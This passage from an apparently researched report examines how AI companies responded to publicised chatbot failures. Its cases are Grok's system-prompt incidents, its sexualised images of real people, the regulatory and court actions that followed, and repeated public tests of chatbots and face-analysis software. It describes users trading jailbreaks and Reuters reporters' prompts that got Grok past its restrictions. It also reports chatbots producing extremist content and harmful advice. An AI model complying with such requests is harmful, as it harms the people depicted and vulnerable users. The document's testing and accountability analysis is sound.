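The lawsuits came too late to have caused the changes of 2025, although Florida's may have added pressure on OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT for Teens two months later. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the alleged harms may predate that launch. OpenAI could still face penalties for earlier conduct, but the argument for new court-ordered safeguards could be weaker if the current version works, which the states doubt. Their suits also rest on consumer protection law, which makes OpenAI's promises about safety part of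 the case. The states could therefore have another claim if parents rely on an advertised alert that never arrives.

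## Grok: three exposures and partial restrictions

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, failed in public three times within eight months. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In July it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages, and from late December it turned photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Its developer, Elon Musk's xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), stopped the first two failures within a day or two. It took more than a week to restrict the images, and users could still make them in several ways.

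### May 2025: one edit to the system prompt

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering harmless questions on X with claims about the killing of white South Africans. On Thursday night, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*. The modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

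A model gets its system prompt with every conversation, so an instruction such as "answer briefly" affects every reply. An employee can edit a few sentences of the prompt on the company's servers without changing the model, and the next conversation starts with the new text. Retraining the model takes much longer and requires new tests. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce its flattery. But a bad edit spreads just as fast, and at xAI one was apparently able to reach the public without anyone approving it.

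xAI did not disclose who had made the edit or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok told users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". That fits what it was posting, but a chatbot can invent instructions as easily as anything else. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised change. If both explanations are true, the company had failed for three months to control who could edit the prompt.

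The first change to the product was a patch that removed the edit. xAI gave the time of the edit to within minutes, but press accounts don't give a time for its removal. Gizmodo described the failure in the past tense after Thursday's statement, so the response took at most two days.

xAI also announced three policy changes: extra checks before anyone could alter the prompt, constant monitoring of Grok's replies, and publication of the system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* quotes the company's promise that the public could review every prompt change and give feedback. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

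### July 2025: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler.

xAI stopped Grok's public replies that evening. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to the chatbot privately, so this was a restriction rather than a withdrawal of the whole product. The response time was less than a day.

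Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI gave a different one, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored discarded instructions for the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July in California. The company said it had since removed the old code and "refactored the entire system".

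xAI stressed that the cause had nothing to do with the underlying language model. On the same day, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports. Both statements could be true, because a model can have absorbed extremist material in training and express it only when an instruction brings it out. In that case, xAI had removed the trigger and left the underlying tendency for a later model to fix.

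### What the published prompts showed

The July failure was a good test of xAI's promise of openness because the company had begun publishing Grok's prompts two months earlier. Publication helped at first, because Czopek could quote the "politically incorrect" line on 10 July from the published prompts, a source reporters had lacked in May, without relying on a leak or on Grok's own account.

But the instructions that xAI blamed two days later apparently came from other code. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which is so similar to the published line that outsiders could reasonably think they had already found the cause. They learned about the discarded instructions only when xAI chose to quote them.

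A published prompt has other limits. Readers have to trust that the file on GitHub is the one Grok is using. They also can't see how xAI trained the model, which posts the software passes to it, or what the filters block. Public feedback on a prompt change doesn't help much if the change is already live, as it was in July.

In November 2026 Virginia's attorney general cited xAI's published prompt material as evidence in a lawsuit over the sexualised images. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the state says the material told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. If xAI had not published its instructions, the state might have had to wait for a court to make the company hand them over.

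### Late December 2025: sexualised images on request

xAI launched Grok's image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Users could give Grok a photo of a real person and describe the change they wanted. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to show people in revealing clothes. Because it often posted the result publicly on X, a woman could find an altered picture of herself under her own post.

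Two estimates of the scale circulated widely, and they measure different things.

- *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis, reported by Bloomberg, that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period. If Grok had kept up that rate all day, it would have made about 161,000. One day at the height of a craze is a poor basis for a monthly or yearly total.
- Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days and scaled up the result.

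The 23,000 is therefore an estimate and not a minimum. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the low end would be more than 1,700 images a day. The researchers also had to judge age from appearance, and some sexualised pictures of children fall outside some countries' legal definitions of abuse material.

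### The restrictions of January 2026

X first responded with a warning and left the feature unchanged. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January, X's safety account said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image functions on the platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures, and it probably deterred some subscribers too, since X has their payment details. But it didn't restrict what subscribers could ask for. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

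By 15 January, X had announced a worldwide block on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This was the first restriction aimed at the harmful pictures themselves.

At the same time, X said it would stop Grok from generating new images of real people in revealing clothes wherever such images are illegal. Editing starts from an uploaded photo, while generating starts from a written description, which might name a celebrity. Grok could still generate these images in countries with no law against them.

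A block by country also depends on the user's location, even though the harm occurs where the victim is. A user in a country without such a law could make a picture of someone in a country with one, and everyone could see it on X.

Virginia alleges that, despite all these measures, people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around the remaining limits, and that the companies were slow to block them. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, described X's new measures narrowly, welcoming them as a way to stop people using "the Grok account", meaning the bot's public account on X, to create intimate images.

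### Reuters' re-test

For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026), nine Reuters reporters tested the restrictions soon after X announced them. The reporters, six men and three women according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, uploaded photos and asked the chatbot to sexualise them. They told Grok that the person in the photo had not consented or would be humiliated.

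Malwarebytes, a security company, gives the results:

| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second, five days later | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. The lower rate in the second round could mean that xAI had tightened its filters between rounds. But with so few prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

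The reporters chose prompts to find Grok's limits, so their test doesn't measure how often it would have granted ordinary requests. The test also didn't show that X's announcement was wholly false. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public account was no longer producing pictures in the same numbers. The restriction had worked there but mostly failed in private chats, where a user could still make a picture and post it anywhere.

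The best evidence against xAI is that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts and warned the reporters about non-consensual content. The technology at the time could therefore easily have refused these prompts.

The OECD's monitor recorded the re-test as a new incident, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). Someone who read only the January entries could conclude that X had fixed the problem.

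### Press coverage, regulators and the order of events

| Date | Press and authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | | Image editing launches |
| Early January 2026 | Reports of undressed women and children spread | Warning to users |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | Images for paying users only |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
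| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| By 15 January | | Block on editing real people, and blocks by country |
| 26 January | European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 3 February | Reuters publishes its re-test | |
| 26 March | Amsterdam court bans the images | |

xAI took at most 11 days to respond to the images, since the editing feature didn't exist before 29 December. That is slow by its own standards. In July it had stopped Grok's public replies on the day the antisemitic posts spread, and it could have stopped the public image replies just as quickly while it worked out better rules. Meta took about three days to remove the Instagram photo function from Muse Image.

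Each restriction closely followed a move by a regulator. X introduced the paying-user limit on 9 January, the deadline reported by Mann (2026) in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. The stronger blocks came within days of the first national bans and Ofcom's formal investigation. Rankin describes the paying-user limit as a response to the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and to investigations elsewhere, but the limit came a day before the first ban.

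This order of events suggests that press coverage alone was not enough to make X act, at least not in the first week. Ofcom said it had acted on "deeply concerning reports", so the coverage probably had much of its effect by giving regulators a reason to write to X. X may also have been preparing the restrictions anyway, with the dates close only because so much happened in two weeks.

xAI may also have been less willing to act because the images were closer to what it wanted to sell. Nobody at xAI had advertised a bot that praised Hitler, whereas the company had marketed a "spicy mode" for sexual content. Stopping the replies in July cost it little, but a strict filter in January would have removed something that some customers were paying for.

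### The national blocks and Ofcom

The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were the fastest and shortest official actions. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after 22. Both had lifted their blocks before Reuters published the evidence that Grok could still produce the images in private chats.

Ofcom's investigation has lasted much longer. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography, but that a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot can fall outside all three. Ofcom could investigate pictures on X but not the separate Grok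 service that made some of them, which is the same gap that X's restrictions left.

In February and March, Ofcom ran its own test of X and Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one product change that came out of the work. Ofcom had found that users of some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

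The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) presented the October update as "disclosing new restrictions on the Grok AI chatbot". But Ofcom's page describes a fix to X's age checks and says the fault was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok, so the fix shouldn't count as a fourth restriction on the images.

By October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding or a fine. X could respond to any provisional finding before Ofcom made a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

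### The European Commission and the Amsterdam court

The Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X did this before bringing Grok's functions to users in the EU. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had still not reached a decision.

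The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, including its blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department asked in September to support X's court challenge to that fine. The Commission can therefore expect Washington as well as X to oppose another fine. A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, although Vergnolle doubts that it will help more than enforcing the existing rules.

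Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works against online sexual abuse, got a binding order much sooner. It went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from making child abuse material in the Netherlands and from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent. The companies had to confirm in writing how they were complying. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make the banned images.

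xAI told the court that its measures worked. The judge rejected this after Offlimits produced a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. Here a small re-test had immediate legal consequences. One successful example can't give a failure rate, but it is enough to disprove a claim that the safeguards prevent the images.

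The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. PPC Land reports that the cap applies separately to each of three companies, so the total could reach €30 million. No payment seems to have been reported, and it is unclear whether that is because Grok complied or because nobody has enforced the order.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban effectively applies worldwide. Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives, so it can reliably protect Dutch residents only by refusing these requests from everyone. This is the winning side's interpretation, but the reasoning is sound, and it shows the weakness of X's country-by-country blocks.

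### The American states and xAI's defence

Thirty-five US state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it was preventing the images, and California's attorney general sent a letter ordering it to stop, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. Virginia and Oregon then sued on 23 November 2026, more than ten months after the first restrictions. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, the profits from the alleged violations and an order against further ones. Neither case had produced a ruling by early December.

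xAI's position is that it had "acted promptly" once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool. It calls sexual images of minors and explicit images of people made without their consent unacceptable, and says it acts against accounts and notifies the police. Company representatives had not yet replied when the first version of the story, OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), appeared that day.

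This defence is partly reasonable, since users chose the victims and wrote the requests, and many were probably committing crimes. But "found ways to misuse" fits people who traded jailbreaks better than the ordinary user in early January, who needed only a photo and a few words. The company had also invested little in preventing misuse. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

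Like the states suing OpenAI, Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law. Both suits draw heavily on journalists' investigations of how the companies responded. Virginia argues that X's January statements about blocking edits of real people were "false, deceptive or misleading". If the courts accept this argument, X could owe penalties for announcing a fix that did not work as described, on top of any liability for the images.

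## Repeated public tests: whether the reported failures went away

Reuters' re-test showed that Grok could still sexualise photos of real people, but measuring whether a product is improving takes at least two rounds of tests with similar questions and scoring. Outsiders have rarely managed this for chatbots, and the results have been mixed. The BBC found serious problems in 51% of chatbots' news answers in one round and 37% in the next. Over a similar period, another series of tests found that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims almost doubled, partly because they had stopped refusing to answer.

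### Gender Shades and its re-test

The best-designed re-test predates generative AI. It covered software that IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold to other businesses for guessing from a photo whether a person is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products on photos of members of parliament, roughly balanced by sex and skin tone. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was never above 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, it ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to the project's results page at MIT Media Lab.

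Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the three products. They also tested products from two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. In the table, the gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
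|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies' error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group their products had served worst, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, still had error rates much like those of the named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates should have been lower. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they released their new versions, which is more direct evidence that the study influenced them.

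This was not a randomised experiment, however. The researchers chose the original three companies for reasons such as market share, rather than testing all five products first and then drawing lots to decide which companies to name. They added Amazon later because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, which means Kairos had also been exposed to some of the publicity. Neither company has a result from 2017, so Amazon could have improved a great deal before it was tested, or not at all.

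Allmendinger and colleagues cite the re-test as evidence that public disclosure can lead companies to reduce risks. That reading is reasonable for the three named companies, but the comparison can't show how much of their improvement came from the publicity.

IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft took 189 and Megvii took 190. Those counts seem to start on 19 December 2017, when the researchers privately sent the companies their paper. The response times would be about 14, 137 and 138 days if counted from 9 February 2018, when The New York Times reported the results. IBM must have started work before the public knew the results.

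IBM also tested its new version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside re-test found 16.97%. IBM had counted only guesses made with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the faces its software was most likely to get wrong.

A real improvement on one task may not carry over to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

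### News answers

The BBC's first study of chatbots' news answers, published in February 2025, used responses from December 2024. The BBC ran a second round in late May and early June 2025 as part of a larger project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results.

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. On each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

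Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%). Gemini did worst, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because its sources were missing, wrong or impossible to check. The rate for the other three assistants was between 30% and 37%. Some mistakes were very basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

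Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its own results can show a change.

| Answers with a significant issue | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall from 51% to 37% is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The fall in accuracy problems is less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

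The BBC also used a new set of questions in the second round and switched from paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to the free ones, and both changes could have affected the scores. If the free versions were weaker, the comparison understates the improvement.

The BBC's criticism probably didn't cause much of the improvement. Gemini improved most on accuracy, from 46% of answers with a significant issue to 25%, and by the second round it was running on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy didn't improve. Ordinary model upgrades seem a more likely cause than a campaign to fix news answers. The BBC also named all four products from the start, so it had no unnamed products to serve as a comparison, as Amazon and Kairos did.

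OpenAI replied to the first study by pointing to its work with partners on more accurate citations. The companies could reasonably object to the test. The broadcasters told each chatbot to use their reporting where possible. Few users do this, and it created extra chances to misquote the broadcasters. The journalists' employers also compete with chatbots for readers. But these objections apply more to the scores in each round than to the change between rounds, because the BBC used much the same method each time.

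The BBC and the EBU do not seem to have published another round by early December 2026, so their series has only two data points, both from before GPT-5.

### False claims and falling refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits ten leading chatbots. It takes ten false claims circulating online and puts each one to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. That makes 300 replies per audit. NewsGuard records whether each reply debunks the claim, repeats it or declines to answer.

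The share of chatbot replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Over the same year, the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero, as the EBU notes. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which mostly stopped chatbots from declining to discuss recent events but also exposed them to false claims online.

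Each reply repeated the false claim, declined to answer, or debunked the claim. The share that debunked it also rose, from 51% to 65%. Correct and false answers were therefore both more common in 2025.

Among answered prompts, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so the end of refusals doesn't automatically account for the whole increase. If the chatbots had answered the other 31 of every 100 prompts with the old error rate, false replies would have risen from 18 to about 26 per 100 prompts, roughly half the actual increase to 35.

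But the prompts that chatbots used to decline were probably harder than the rest. If the chatbots got 17 of those 31 wrong, that alone would explain the increase, even if they did no worse on the prompts they were already answering. NewsGuard also tests new false claims over time, and some are harder to spot than others.

A chatbot can get better at every kind of question and still score worse. In an invented example, a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. The old model answers the easy questions and refuses the hard ones, 24 of which it would have got wrong. The new model answers all 100.

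| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 48 right, 12 wrong | 54 right, 6 wrong |
| Hard questions | 40 refused | 24 right, 16 wrong |
| False answers per 100 questions | 12 | 22 |
| False answers per 100 answers given | 20 | 22 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes as the old model would have made on the easy questions, and a third fewer on the hard ones. Its false-answer rate still rises, even with refusals excluded, because it now attempts harder questions. Conversely, a company could lower its false-answer rate by making its chatbot refuse more hard questions.

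The higher rate may still be harmful. The new model gives 30 more correct answers and 10 more false ones, which may be worthwhile for a pub quiz but not for questions about medicine doses. A test should therefore report correct, false and refused answers separately.

Refusals became rarer in the news tests too, falling from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the international one. Among the BBC's own answers, though, accuracy improved slightly. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, yet it still improved most. A model can refuse less often without making more errors if it has improved enough to handle the extra questions. One obstacle is that common training and evaluation methods reward a lucky guess over an admission of uncertainty, according to OpenAI research cited by the EBU.

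Chatbots did better in a newer test, which NPR and NewsGuard ran using false stories spread by foreign states (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, August 2026). The chatbots mostly pushed back on the stories and did better than traditional search results. AI summaries in search engines did worse than traditional results but still pushed back more often than not. The result can't be treated as a continuation of NewsGuard's earlier series, because false stories from foreign states may be easier or harder to recognise than the claims in its regular audits.

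### Harmful advice before and after GPT-5

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as safer than GPT-4o for people in distress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group whose researchers had posed as vulnerable adolescents, tested this by sending both models the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In October 2025 it reported that 43% of GPT-4o's replies (52) and 53% of GPT-5's (63) were harmful.

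The comparison was fair because both models received identical prompts, but a difference of 11 replies would arise by chance about one time in six. The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. In August, before GPT-5's release, the group rated 1,200 ChatGPT responses to a different set of 60 prompts and found 53% harmful. That is about the same as GPT-5's rate, so comparing only those two figures would suggest that nothing had changed.

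OpenAI objected that the group had used the API and so had missed safeguards in the ChatGPT app. It also said the results did not reflect improvements it had made in early October.

Kirgis and colleagues found some support for both objections. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. But GPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat window than through the API, so a company can't assume its app would have passed a test that its API failed.

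They also compared their API tests from early October with another benchmark's mid-August results from the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, it showed about ten times as much good behaviour as bad, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a change in grading probably doesn't explain the reversal.

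OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on 3 October, which may well explain the reversal. If the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the earlier version, its results could have been correct at the time of the test but out of date by publication. They would still have described a product that people had been using for weeks.

### Election information, from 2024 to 2026

Elections are an obvious time for outsiders to test chatbots again, but different groups have run the tests, and none has repeated an earlier test exactly.

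In January 2024 a panel of experts, including election officials, rated five AI models' answers to questions that voters might ask. The AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) says the aim was to test the models in realistic settings where mistakes could do harm, instead of trying to trick them. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. More than a third were incomplete, harmful or both. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that nearly two-thirds of Gemini's answers were inaccurate.

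OpenAI's model was the most accurate, with errors in about 19% of answers. OpenAI had promised that month to direct ChatGPT users to CanIVote.org, an official source of voting information, but its model never mentioned the site in the test. The testers' Los Angeles Times article, *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), quotes OpenAI's reply that it was committed to elevating accurate voting information. Google said it was regularly making technical improvements.

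OpenAI's promise was about ChatGPT, but the testers explain in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that they used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. The missing referrals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to ChatGPT users. Meta similarly objected that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not something the public would ask about elections. That is a fair point about who would see the answers, though developers can build public chatbots on such a model. Llama 2's false answers included a "Vote by Text" service for Californians, who can't vote by text message.

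By 2026 the companies were letting their chatbots say more. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported in September that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were opening up to questions about the US midterm elections. Three groups tested chatbots before the vote:

- In May, Forum AI published results from more than 3,100 questions on many subjects, which it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, puts the total at more than 12,500 responses.
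- In September, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) adds that 12% could have misled someone and affected their ability to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.
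- In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the group's own announcement, says that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

The reported error rates fell from about half in 2024 to 36%, 29% and then 14% within a few months of 2026, but this is not a trend, because each group counted different things. More than half of ISD's 29% were incomplete or unclear answers. Only about 12% of all the answers it tested were inaccurate or outdated, close to the 13.9% that Innovating for the Public Good found a month later. Forum AI counted any factual error, and its questions went beyond voting rules.

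The gap between half in 2024 and about one in eight in late 2026 is large enough to suggest some real progress on voting information, but nobody can say how much because the tests covered different kinds of systems. In 2024 the testers used five models, two of which anyone could download, and no consumer chatbots. In 2026 the products were consumer chatbots and search features, most of which could look up current rules.

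The October test covered seven products and used the exact wording of common Google searches. The group had collected 151,872 answers by then, but it calculated its 13.9% figure from a smaller sample and didn't give that sample's size in the announcement. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Meta and OpenAI could make much the same objection in 2024, but this time the testers said they had got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. The answers from October can't confirm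 that, so it remains an announced fix until somebody tests Copilot again.

Refusals also make these scores harder to interpret. The chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a company made its chatbot answer all the Spanish questions, Spanish speakers would get more help, but they could also get more wrong answers.

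By collecting answers repeatedly, the nonprofit caught a change that a single test would have missed. Over the whole project, social media made up 6% of the chatbots' citations and campaign websites 4.6%. In October, however, the chatbots suddenly cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social media combined. The announcement doesn't explain the switch. A chatbot's sources can shift this much in the final weeks before an election, even when the questions stay the same.

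### Which scores can be compared

The difference between two scores measures a change in a product only if most other things stayed the same. The table shows whether they did for each set of tests.

| Tests | What stayed the same | What differed | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades, 2017 and 2018 | Photos, task and scoring | Product versions | The size of the change at the three named companies |
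| BBC news answers, 2024 and 2025 | The four chatbots and most of the scoring | Questions and account types | The direction of change, and roughly its size |
| NewsGuard, August 2024 and August 2025 | Type of prompt and scoring | False claims and willingness to answer | More false replies reached users, but not that the models got worse |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | The 120 prompts and the API | Model | A possible difference between two models, not the effect of later fixes |
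| GPT-5 API, August and October 2025 | Opening prompts, model name and grader | The version behind the name | A large change in behaviour under the same name |
| Election tests, 2024 to 2026 | The general subject | Almost everything else | No measurable trend |

When a test repeats the same questions, a company that knows them can fix its product's answers to those questions alone. Google removed its AI summaries for two liver-test searches, which would have looked like a complete fix to anyone who repeated those searches, but at first slightly reworded searches still brought up summaries. Buolamwini and her colleagues partly avoided this problem by not giving their photos to the companies or the public between rounds. Chatbot testers could similarly publish half of their questions and keep the rest secret for the next round. If a chatbot then improved only on the published half, its maker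 probably corrected those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

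## What predicts a response

A re-test can show that a product changed, but rarely why. In the cases so far, companies mostly acted fastest when they could easily switch something off, and several of the largest changes came under legal pressure. Publicity seems to have played a part in most cases, though usually alongside other factors. Some of the best evidence that publicity can cause a change comes from Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. An engineer reported harmful prompts internally, and Microsoft blocked several of them only after he made the complaint public three weeks later.

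### Forty contested algorithms

Johnson and colleagues, whose study includes Tessa, looked for differences between the algorithms that organisations abandon and the ones they keep. They define abandonment as deciding to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. They reviewed every incident posted before 2024 in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and Not My AI (a collection of Latin American cases), then added others from web searches and conversations with experts. They chose 40 systems from these cases, in areas such as policing, welfare, hiring and chatbots. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them.

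For each system they built a timeline from news articles, court documents, social media posts and other public records. They then compared the systems that organisations dropped within days with those that lasted for months or years, and arrived at seven factors:

- Organisations dropped consumer products sooner than systems they used on people who might not know about them, such as policing software.
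- They gave up a stand-alone product, such as a chatbot, more easily than a system on which other processes depended.
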